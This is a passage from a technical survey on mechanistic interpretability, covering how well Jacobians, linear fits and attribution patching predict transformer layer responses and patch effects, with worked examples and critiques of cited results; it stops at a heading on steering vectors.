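The response is strong because adjacent layers tend to partly undo each other, as mentioned earlier. Patrawala and colleagues found this tendency in five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Over about 100,000 tokens, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4, compared with about ±0.016 typically for random directions. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other.

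The pattern comes from training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. The MLPs seem to make most of the corrections, because their outputs oppose those of both the preceding MLP and the preceding attention sublayer.

The Jacobian J shows which parts of a contribution the next layer removes. For a unit vector v, vᵀJv is the amount the layer adds along v per unit of a small step in that direction. If the value is −1, the layer cancels the step along v, and if it is positive, the layer amplifies the step. The eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix ½(J + Jᵀ) are the values of vᵀJv for its unit eigenvectors, and about 3,000 of the 4,096 were negative.

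Patrawala and colleagues then looked at the 50 eigenvectors that contributed most to a. When the two layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the second layer almost completely cancelled some parts of a and amplified others. Otherwise, the eigenvalues clustered around zero. The proposed explanation is that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but the experiments do not test this directly.

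When a layer's response cancels most of a step, the relative error is much larger for the new residual stream than for the layer's own contribution. If a layer removes 90% of a step and the linear prediction of this response is off by 5%, the error is 4.5% of the original step, or 45% of the part that remains.

As the preceding contribution was varied from α = −1 to α = 1, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against a, and the cosine between them changed almost linearly with α. Above α = 2, this correction began to weaken. The near-linear change in cosine is only weak evidence of a linear response, because a cosine depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths, so even an exactly linear response would usually give a curved plot.

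### Jacobians at different inputs

Computing a new Jacobian for every input takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to reuse one. Skifstad and colleagues tested how similar a layer's Jacobians are across inputs by computing 50 for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and comparing every pair.

Their score uses the singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions that J maps them to, and Σ holds the factors by which J stretches them. For two Jacobians, the score keeps the m largest stretch factors and their output directions:

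similarity = ‖(U₁Σ₁)ᵀ(U₂Σ₂)‖_* / (‖Σ₁‖_F ‖Σ₂‖_F)

The norm in the numerator is the sum of the singular values of the matrix inside it. Each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared stretch factors. The score is 1 when the leading output directions and their relative stretch factors match, and 0 when the two sets of output directions are perpendicular.

The similarity for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. It was around 0.5 in the middle layers for prompts about the same concept. Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B showed similar patterns. Mixing code prompts with Japanese or adversarial ones weakened the alignment but didn't eliminate it.

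This is evidence that a layer's largest responses tend to lie along the same few output directions. It doesn't show that two Jacobians make the same predictions, because the score leaves out the input directions V. Suppose one Jacobian maps input direction v₁ to output direction u, another maps a perpendicular direction v₂ to the same u, and both map everything else to zero. Their similarity is 1, but for a step along v₁, the first predicts a change along u and the second predicts no change. The score also doesn't depend on sign, so J and −J count as identical.

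Even two identical Jacobians don't guarantee a small error for a step from one input to the other. For a smooth layer f, the true change is the average of the Jacobian's prediction along the whole path:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + sδ)δ ds

The linear prediction uses only the value of J(x + sδ)δ at s = 0. It is accurate if that value stays nearly constant along the step from x to x + δ. Comparing only the two ends of the step can miss a large change between them.

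Skifstad and colleagues also estimated the error itself. They assume that the gap r between the true change and the linear prediction satisfies

‖r(δ)‖ ≤ ½L‖δ‖²

for some constant L in each layer. To estimate L, they linearized the layers around one sequence of activations and ran the model on a randomly chosen prompt, with a steering controller pulling its activations towards that sequence. At each layer, they measured the remaining deviation δ and the gap r, calculated 2‖r‖/‖δ‖², and took the largest value over the samples.

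If the bound holds, the error stays below a tolerance ε for steps along u of length up to 2ε‖Ju‖/L. When J roughly preserves the length of a step, ‖Ju‖ is about 1, so a 10% tolerance allows steps up to about 0.2/L. L has units of inverse activation length, so comparing its value between models requires accounting for the length of their activations.

In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the bound built from these estimates held at every layer. On Japanese and adversarial prompts, larger linearization errors made the bound looser, although the controller's tracking remained stable. The test is limited because the controller keeps deviations smaller than they would otherwise be, so a small tracking error is partly a result of good control.

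The estimate of L also depends on the step size. For a GELU neuron that starts at zero, a step of 0.1 gives 0.80, which matches the true curvature at zero. A step of 3 gives only 0.33, because at that size the gap between the output and its linear approximation grows more slowly than the square of the step. An estimate from long steps can therefore be too small for short ones. Estimates from short steps can also be too small for longer ones in a gated MLP or near a sudden change in the output.

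### One matrix for many inputs

The global linear fits mentioned earlier capture an MLP's average behaviour over many tokens, which can differ greatly from its behaviour near one input. For one GELU neuron with standard normal pre-activations, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.28, and explains 72% of the variance in the neuron's output. But the neuron's slope is 1.09 at z = 2 and −0.01 at z = −3, so the fitted line predicts the effect of a small step badly at both points.

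*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* tests such fits by replacing one MLP at a time and measuring how much the model's perplexity rises. The table lists the layers where replacement raises perplexity the least and the most, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Cheapest layer | Rise in perplexity | Most expensive layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
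| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 29% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513% |

The GPT-2 Medium figures exclude the first layer, where *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* describes the degradation as catastrophic. Results vary widely between model families. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single MLP with a linear map degraded performance by less than 4%, while in Pythia-2.8B replacing the first MLP ruined the model.

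A small increase in perplexity after replacing an MLP with a linear approximation doesn't necessarily mean that the MLP is nearly linear. Perplexity measures the effect on the whole model, so replacing a very nonlinear MLP could raise it only slightly if later layers make little use of that MLP's output. Comparing the increase with the one caused by deleting the MLP would help to separate these cases.

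The linear replacement also made almost no difference at most token positions, but a small share needed the full MLP. The token itself did not predict which ones. The replacement's average effect on a word in one set of Wikipedia articles had a correlation of only 0.04 with its effect on the same word in another set, so a list of words that need nonlinear processing would not be reliable. The surrounding context mattered more, although even a classifier with access to the full activation predicted the need only slightly better than chance. Measuring the linear range on only a few prompts could easily miss the positions that need the full MLP.

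*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* concludes that some nonlinear MLPs in GPT-2 Medium were harmful. After further training, a version with four MLPs replaced by linear maps had 10.2% lower perplexity than the original model. But ordinary fine-tuning without the replacements lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so the result doesn't support that conclusion. A version that switched between the linear map and the full MLP at each position lowered perplexity by 17.3%, but most of that gain could also have come from the extra training.

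*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies the lens's averaged Jacobian, which falls between a global fit and a Jacobian at one input. If an MLP's inputs follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the matrix from a global least-squares fit. In the GELU example, both give a slope of 0.5. Real inputs aren't exactly normal, so the two matrices will differ, but both can hide large differences between individual inputs.

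Researchers have also used the Jacobian at one input to make predictions about very different inputs. In early case studies with sparse autoencoders, from the winter of 2023–24, they examined features in small GELU transformers with one and two layers. They differentiated a feature's activation with respect to the MLP's input at one token, which gave a direction in the residual stream. They took the dot product of this direction with every token's embedding to predict which tokens would activate the feature.

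This method showed that an unrelated Hindi character also activated a feature that had seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. Swapping one token for another is a large step, so the local direction was useful well away from the point where it was calculated. But this use requires only a rough ranking of tokens, which can be correct even when the predicted sizes are far off.

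The method was less reliable for a feature that responds to the ending "'t", as in "don't". Attention appeared irrelevant to the feature under the linear approximation, but appeared to matter when the researchers replaced the attention outputs with those from other inputs. They also sometimes had to treat LayerNorm's scale as a constant, ignoring its derivative, to get useful results.

### Plateaus between two prompts

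Some experiments move gradually from one real activation to another. The idea grew out of the 2024 work on GPT-2 small, in which Stefan Heimersheim rotated activations from real text towards matched random activations while keeping their length constant. The model's next-token distribution barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. At that angle, the activation has moved by 68% of its length, far beyond the 10% to 20% at which the random-sign estimates reach a 10% error.

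Part of this flat region comes from measuring change with the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, which grows with the square of a small change and so starts out flat even if the logits respond linearly. The comparison with artificial starting points is more informative. When the starting activation was random, the divergence began to rise immediately. One explanation is that the model suppresses small amounts of noise around realistic activations, but Heimersheim warns that GPT-2 may simply behave oddly on activations it never normally produces.

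Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the work to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts, recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, and replaced the first prompt's activation A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, where B is the activation from the second prompt. At each value, they measured how far the final residual stream had moved. This is an ordinary distance, so a linear response would give a straight line from the start.

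Between the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely moved at first, changed abruptly near the middle, and then barely moved again. For two versions of a sentence about a dusty book, ending in "mist" and "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, where different activations lead to similar predictions.

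The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, possibly because they make finer distinctions. A straight distance curve does not prove that the response is linear, since the output's direction could change as the step grows.

Training seems to create the stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the curves were nearly straight in randomly initialized OLMo models and became sharper with more training. They were also sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

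A stable region is much larger than a region in which no neuron changes sign. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between the start and end of an interpolation, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary. Counting sign changes is therefore a poor way to predict where the output will jump, perhaps because many of them have little effect or cancel each other.

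The later experiments, on GPT-2 Large, traced the plateaus to the MLP blocks. They interpolated between prompts that differed only in their last token and measured how close the output was to each of the two original outputs. They then froze the attention or MLP blocks by fixing each block's output at its average over the interpolation. The plateaus disappeared only when the MLP blocks were frozen.

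The plateaus gradually became flatter and the jump steeper as the number of layers between the interpolation and the point of measurement increased. Earlier layers had a stronger effect, but a jump still appeared when the interpolation was late in the model.

The overall size of each MLP's Jacobian, measured at each point as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, spiked at the boundary. The spikes were narrower in deeper layers. More neurons changed sign per unit of distance there as well. This measure covers all input directions, so multiplying the Jacobian by the actual step would test more directly why the output jumps.

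Normalization may still contribute to plateaus in the ordinary model, even though the version without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves. The residual stream became shorter near the boundary, which makes the normalized input more sensitive there. The model without LayerNorm was also fine-tuned from an ordinary GPT-2, so its other parts may have learned to replace LayerNorm.

### How a small derivative can precede a jump

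Two GELU neurons are enough to produce a plateau. Let α be the position between two prompts, and let the output be

¼GELU(40α − 18) − ¼GELU(40α − 22)

Both neurons start closed. The first opens shortly before the halfway point and the second shortly after it. Once both are open, their changes cancel and the output stays at 1.

| α | Pre-activations | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18 and −22 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
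| 0.4 | −2 and −6 | −0.01 | −0.9 |
| 0.45 | 0 and −4 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 and −2 | 0.50 | 11.7 |
| 0.55 | 4 and 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 22 and 18 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

The linear approximation at α = 0 predicts that the output never changes. This is almost exactly right until α reaches about 0.4, but the approximation misses the whole jump in the output after that. The slope at α = 1 is also zero, so the derivatives at the two ends match even though the outputs differ.

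Starting in the middle, at α = 0.5, gives the opposite error. The predicted rise over the remaining distance is 5.9, while the true rise is 0.5. The second-order term doesn't help in either case, because the curvature is practically zero at the start, where both neurons are closed, and exactly zero in the middle, where the two neurons' curvatures cancel.

A deep model can produce a much steeper jump than any single layer because, by the chain rule, the derivatives of successive layers multiply. If each layer shrinks small differences to 70% of their size on a plateau, only 3% of a difference remains after ten layers. If each layer enlarges differences by 50% at the boundary, they grow by a factor of 58. Only activations very close to the boundary stay near it through all ten layers, because each layer pushes other activations further to one side. This would explain why the spikes in GPT-2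 Large become narrower with depth.

A patch between two such prompts starts on one plateau and ends on another, so an estimate based on the gradient at the start can miss nearly all of the change in the final score.

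## Patches: when gradients misestimate the effect of replacing an activation

Attribution patching, introduced earlier, predicts how a final score will change when a researcher replaces the activation of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head, with its value from another prompt. If a is the original activation, a′ is the replacement and δ = a′ − a is the step, the true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

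where M is the score as a function of this one activation. The attribution estimate is the linear prediction ∇M(a)·δ, which uses the gradient at a.

The two prompts determine this step. Halving it would give the effect of an activation that neither prompt produces, so researchers can shorten it only by choosing more similar prompts or patching smaller components.

Nanda compared the estimated and measured effects of patches in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bag. The estimates were good for attention heads and most layer outputs but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Patching the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed at that position, so the relative step is large. The first MLP layer in this model seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, and because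 tokens are discrete, there is little reason to expect the model to respond smoothly between two of them.

LayerNorm was another suspected cause of error, because its derivative ignores the part of a step that is parallel to the residual-stream vector. However, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small and found that gradient estimates for residual-stream patches were no more accurate. The model's other nonlinear parts are apparently enough to make these estimates inaccurate.

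Accuracy on one model is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.089, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted that one type of input change would have the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

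### Saturation and cancellation

In *AtP*, the first systematic study of these errors, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind identified two ways attribution patching can miss an important component.

The first is saturation. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one score changes, that token's weight follows a sigmoid curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the sigmoid's input starts at −6, where the weight is 0.0025, and a patch moves it to 2, where the weight is 0.88. The linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.02, about 45 times smaller than the actual rise. It also underestimates the effect when a patch opens a closed GELU neuron.

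*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the score changes by about log(1/α), which is 6 in this example. This may be uncommon in ordinary patches. When the paper froze the attention weights, patches of whole activations kept 90% of their effect.

The second problem is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component looks ten times less important than it is.

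Kramár and colleagues address each problem separately in a corrected method called AtP\*. For saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly after a patch to a query or key (the vectors that determine those weights) and linearize only the rest of the model. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

The method for handling cancellation sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, computes the estimates, and repeats this for every layer. It then averages the absolute values, with a small correction for the path that each zeroing removes. In the example, zeroing the gradient through the layer that carries the indirect effect raises the estimate from 0.01 to 1.00, so the average no longer hides the component. The method requires one backward pass per layer.

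"AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" compares attribution patching, AtP\* and other methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes each needs to find and verify the most important components. Ordinary attribution patching beat the alternatives, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* usually improved on it. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. But these tests measured whether the estimates ranked components usefully, which doesn't require accurate effect sizes.

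### Using a different slope

A later method, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), changes the slopes themselves. It writes GELU as zΦ(z) and holds Φ(z), the attention weights and the normalization scale constant in the backward pass. It also applies the half rule, described earlier, to multiplicative gates. The method needs no more passes through the model than attribution patching.

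At z = 2, this replaces GELU's slope of 1.09 with 0.98. The new slope is wrong for a very small step but exact for a step that takes the pre-activation to zero. It can still be far off for other long steps. For a pre-activation that moves from −3 to 1, it predicts that the output will rise by 0.005, while the true rise is 0.85.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 IOI prompt pairs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for the changed rules. A few very bad estimates can greatly lower this kind of correlation, so some of the attribution patching estimates may still have been useful. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

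### The second-order term of the final score

Zhang and Wang split the error of attribution patching into two parts:

Δ − ∇M(a)·δ = ½δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the patched activation, and Φ(δ) is the remainder, not the normal distribution function in GELU. The first part resembles the second-order term of a single MLP, but H also contains the curvature of everything between the patched activation and the score, including later MLPs, attention, normalization and, if the score is a log-probability, the final softmax.

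If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the step, the remainder is no larger than L₃‖δ‖³/6. Zhang and Wang checked this bound by estimating L₃ from three points along each step. The bound held for 82% of attention head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss the largest change in the Hessian, which may explain the exceptions.

Their reliability score compares the second-order term with the linear prediction:

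R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a)·δ|)

It estimates the linearization error without running the patch. A value near 0 suggests that the linear estimate is good, and a value near 1 means that the omitted term may be as large as the linear estimate.

The tests covered seven models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They used three kinds of prompt: IOI prompts, "Greater-Than" prompts and prompts that asked for facts. The Greater-Than prompts described a war that lasted "from the year 17XX to the year 17", which the model should continue with a later year. The IOI prompts were altered by swapping the two names, and the other two kinds by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one. The score in the main tests was the log-probability of the correct next token.

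The error of attribution patching depends somewhat on the choice of score. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, it was 33% for the raw logit, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log-probability.

### Correcting the estimate in one step or several

The obvious correction is to add the second-order term:

corrected estimate = ∇M(a)·δ + ½δᵀHδ

For an activation with 4,096 entries, H has almost 17 million, but the correction requires only the vector Hδ. A program can compute this Hessian-vector product by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result, which adds one backward pass.

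The correction removes the error that grows with δ² and leaves the remainder, which grows with δ³. On a long step, the remainder may be larger than the error that the correction removes. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the step into K equal sub-steps and compute a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each. A sub-step is 1/K as long, so the bound on its remainder is 1/K³ as large. There are K sub-steps, so the bound on the total is

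L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²)

The closed GELU neuron from earlier, which moves from z = −3 to z = 1, illustrates this. If the score is the neuron's output, so nothing later in the model adds curvature, the true change is 0.845, but the one-step correction gives −0.296.

With four sub-steps of length 1, the starting points are −3, −2, −1 and 0. Each sub-step contributes the slope plus half the curvature at its starting point. The contributions are −0.027, −0.139, 0.038 and 0.899, which add up to 0.770. Almost all of the change comes from the last sub-step because it starts where the neuron begins to activate.

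| Sub-steps K | Estimate | Gap from true change | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.296 | 1.141 | 8.31 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.614 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 0.770 | 0.075 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.830 | 0.015 | 0.13 |

The bound falls to a quarter each time K doubles, but here the actual gap falls slowly at first and then faster.

### How much the corrections help

For the main comparison, Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute errors for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, then divided that average by the range of true effects across all heads. The table gives this error for seven of their fourteen combinations of model and task.

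| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.41% | 0.62% | not reported |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

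Five steps work very well on IOI in GPT-2 Small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a one-step correction makes the error more than twice as large, because the patch goes beyond the range where a quadratic approximation is useful. With five steps, the error is only slightly lower than with no correction.

The factual tasks barely improve, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the remainder were the main source of error and shrank as 1/K², using five steps instead of one should remove most of it. A sharp jump between two sampled points, like those between plateaus, could explain part of the difference. The gradients may also describe a different intervention from the one the researchers measured.

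Zhang and Wang also state that one step reduces the top-five error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but their results don't support this. Of the fourteen combinations, only Greater-Than in Gemma-2-2B improves that much, by 92%. The other reductions range from 4% to 62%, apart from the increase in Pythia-410M.

The 72% to 90% figures match a different measure, the median reduction over all heads and prompts, including the many heads that have little effect on the score. The next table gives the median relative errors from those tests, where "before" and "after" mean before and after the activation function.

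| Component | Model | Attribution patching | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Neurons, before | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons, before | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons, after | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
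| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Attribution patching is already accurate for a typical head, and the correction makes it more accurate. It is much less accurate for the few heads that matter most, which tend to be the ones researchers want to find.

Correcting the estimates can make them more accurate but leave the ranking of heads almost unchanged. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a measure of agreement with the true ranking of all 144 heads was 0.568 before the one-step correction and 0.567 after it. The gains were near the top of the ranking. On Greater-Than, attribution patching found 70% of the top five heads, and the five-step correction found 83%.

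### Does the error come from the neuron or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network's response to a patch, not from curvature at the patched component. The score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature, f″(z), where f is the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimate with ½f″(z)δ² gave an error of over 750%, far worse than no correction.

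These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Let h = f(z) be the neuron's output. The chain rule gives the curvature of the score with respect to the pre-activation:

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh)·f″(z) + (d²M/dh²)·f′(z)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by dM/dh, the sensitivity of the score to the neuron's output. The second term comes from curvature later in the network. Even if everything after the neuron were linear, the curvature of the score would still depend on dM/dh, which can be positive or negative and varies widely between neurons, so a correlation near zero would not be surprising. The ratio of 2 to 66 also depends on the units of the score, since multiplying the score by ten multiplies the ratio by ten.

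The local correction, as Zhang and Wang write it, also leaves out dM/dh. Suppose that a neuron starts at z = 0, a patch raises its pre-activation by 0.5, and dM/dh is 0.01, so the score rises by 0.01 for each unit of the neuron's output. The true effect is 0.0035 and the linear prediction is 0.0025. When multiplied by dM/dh, the local correction adds 0.0010, which makes the estimate almost exact. Without that factor it adds 0.10, for an error of about 2,900% of the true effect.

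Comparing patches before and after the activation function is a better test. Kramár and colleagues point out that these are the same intervention, because changing a neuron's pre-activation from z to z′ has the same effect as changing its output from f(z) to f(z′). The gradient estimates differ only because one that starts before the activation function linearizes it, while one that starts after uses the exact change in output.

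In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it, over the same number of measurements. Later layers contribute to both errors, so the large difference must come from the neuron's own GELU curve. For single neurons, local curvature therefore causes most of the error, contrary to Zhang and Wang's general conclusion. Taking the gradient after the activation function also leaves less error than the Hessian correction (15.6%) and adds no backward pass.

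Their conclusion fits attention heads and whole MLP outputs much better. A patch to an MLP's output comes after all of that MLP's nonlinear computation, so the 45.6% error in Qwen2.5-1.5B comes entirely from later computation in the network.

None of these experiments measures the linear range of an MLP's own output, which can be very different from that of the final score.

### How well the reliability score finds bad estimates

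The reliability score catches most of the large errors but gives many false alarms. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. With a threshold of R = 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad, though flagging at random would have given about 16%.

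In the same test, the score ranked a bad estimate above a good one 70% of the time. When components were divided into quarters by step length or by the size of the true effect, this rate was above 97% in every quarter except the lowest. Errors among the smallest effects matter less in practice, because a large relative error there may be tiny in absolute terms.

For example, a head in GPT-2 Small that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on IOI, at 0.765, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The actual error was 3.4 times the original estimate, so the score correctly flagged the estimate as unreliable but understated the error.

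The score can also miss a large error because it uses curvature only at the starting point. The open GELU neuron from earlier, which moves from z = 2 to z = −1, has a score of 0.15 but a real error of 35%.

Correcting only the flagged components saves compute, but the benefit depends on the threshold. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. With a threshold of 0.3, the method flagged 7% to 19% of components in three models and reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

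### Gradients along the path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between a and a′ and multiplies the average by δ, without using second derivatives. As the number of points increases, the result approaches the exact effect of the patch.

Zhang and Wang compared integrated gradients with the five-step correction on nine tasks, allowing each method ten backward passes per head. The five-step correction won two comparisons and tied seven. They also report that, on IOI in Pythia-410M, their method had an error of 18.03%, against 18.47% for integrated gradients with 35 points. But integrated gradients with only ten points had an error of 17.26% on that task, so this result is weak evidence for their method. It is strange that using more points didn't reduce the error. Like the factual results, this suggests a source of error other than the Taylor remainder.

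For smooth functions, the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on where the gradients are taken. Over a short step, the midpoint gradient has about a quarter of the error of the second-order correction, and it needs only one backward pass. For the GELU neuron whose input goes from −3 to 1, four midpoint gradients estimate the change in output as 0.835, close to the true 0.845. The two-step correction also uses four backward passes but gives 0.231.

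*Whose Effect Is It?* reaches a similar result in real models, where midpoint-gradient estimates came close to the true effects. On mirrored sets of inputs, the error of the usual starting-point estimate was about −2 times the midpoint error. Numerical integration theory predicts this ratio if each pair appears in both directions. Averaging the two directions then uses the gradients at both ends of the step, so the second-order errors cancel, leaving only higher-order errors.

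### When the exact answer is cheaper

The compute comparisons leave out an important alternative, running the patches directly. For the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang calculate that ten-point integrated gradients would need 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 GPU-days per task. Activation patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt and measures the effects exactly. Computing integrated gradients one head at a time is therefore useful for checking the theory but doesn't save compute. The same is true of a Hessian correction that needs separate passes for each head.

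The one-step correction can avoid this problem because all the patches start from the same run of the model. Zhang and Wang describe computing one Hessian-vector product for all components at once and reading off each component's share. However, component i's share of the joint product is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

where the sum covers every other component j. The extra terms describe interactions between patches, which don't occur when a researcher patches component i alone.

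These interactions can be much larger than a head's own curvature, which is the term the correction needs. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the two in Qwen3-8B on IOI. For each head, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared interactions by the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. Random sign changes can average out the interactions, but this requires many more Hessian-vector products.

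Zhang and colleagues also timed the methods on Gemma-2-9B, where each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. The table gives their results for IOI. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects. The methods in the middle rows correct only the 256 largest estimates.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One-step Hessian correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
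| Four-step Hessian correction | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| Correction from exact measurements | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Activation patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

The four-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336, partly because the program could patch many neurons in one batch. Even so, the result makes the multi-step method hard to justify for neurons.

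Attribution patching had an error of 1.47% here, compared with a median of about 35% for the pre-activation neurons in Pythia. These figures are not directly comparable. The first is a ratio of sums, so neurons with large effects dominate it, while the second is a median of relative errors, which gives a neuron with almost no effect the same weight as an important one.

### Correcting many estimates from a few exact measurements

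Guided-AP, the October 2026 method in the table, looks for patterns in the errors. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error on the test prompts, and each component's error on earlier prompts predicted its error on new ones well. In such a case, exact patching of a few components removes most of the error.

The errors of Gemma's neurons are more spread out, so measuring the largest effects exactly doesn't help as much. But many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a sample of 64 neurons with small, medium and large estimated effects, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the unmeasured neurons. They also patch another 192 neurons, the ones with the largest estimates.

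Across three tasks, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time measuring exactly only the effects with the largest estimates. The sample must be representative. In eight of nine tests, estimating the common error from the neurons with the largest effects made the other estimates worse.

Rounding may cause some of the common error. Every measured effect is a difference from the same baseline score, so a rounding error in that score shifts all the effects by the same amount. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final scores with 64-bit numbers but kept the original estimates, the improvement on IOI fell from 17% to 10%. On factual prompts it fell only from 26% to 23%, so rounding can't explain all of the common error.

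They also used errors from earlier prompts to correct the estimate of a component's average effect over many new prompts, without measuring the exact effect on any of them. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the error of the averages on factual tasks by 75% to 79%. In the cases where the correction helped, it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as the initial measurements used.

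On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large, and the errors on those prompts probably differed from those on the rest. Correcting an average makes it more accurate only if the correction has the right sign and is less than twice as large as the true average error.

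## How far a steering vector can be scaled before its effect stops being proportional

Users of steering vectors often assume that the effect is proportional to the coefficient, so doubling the coefficient doubles the effect and reversing its sign reverses the effect. If this holds over a range that includes small coefficients, the linear prediction is exact over that range, because the ratio of effect to coefficient is constant and therefore equals the slope at zero.

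### Probability and log-odds

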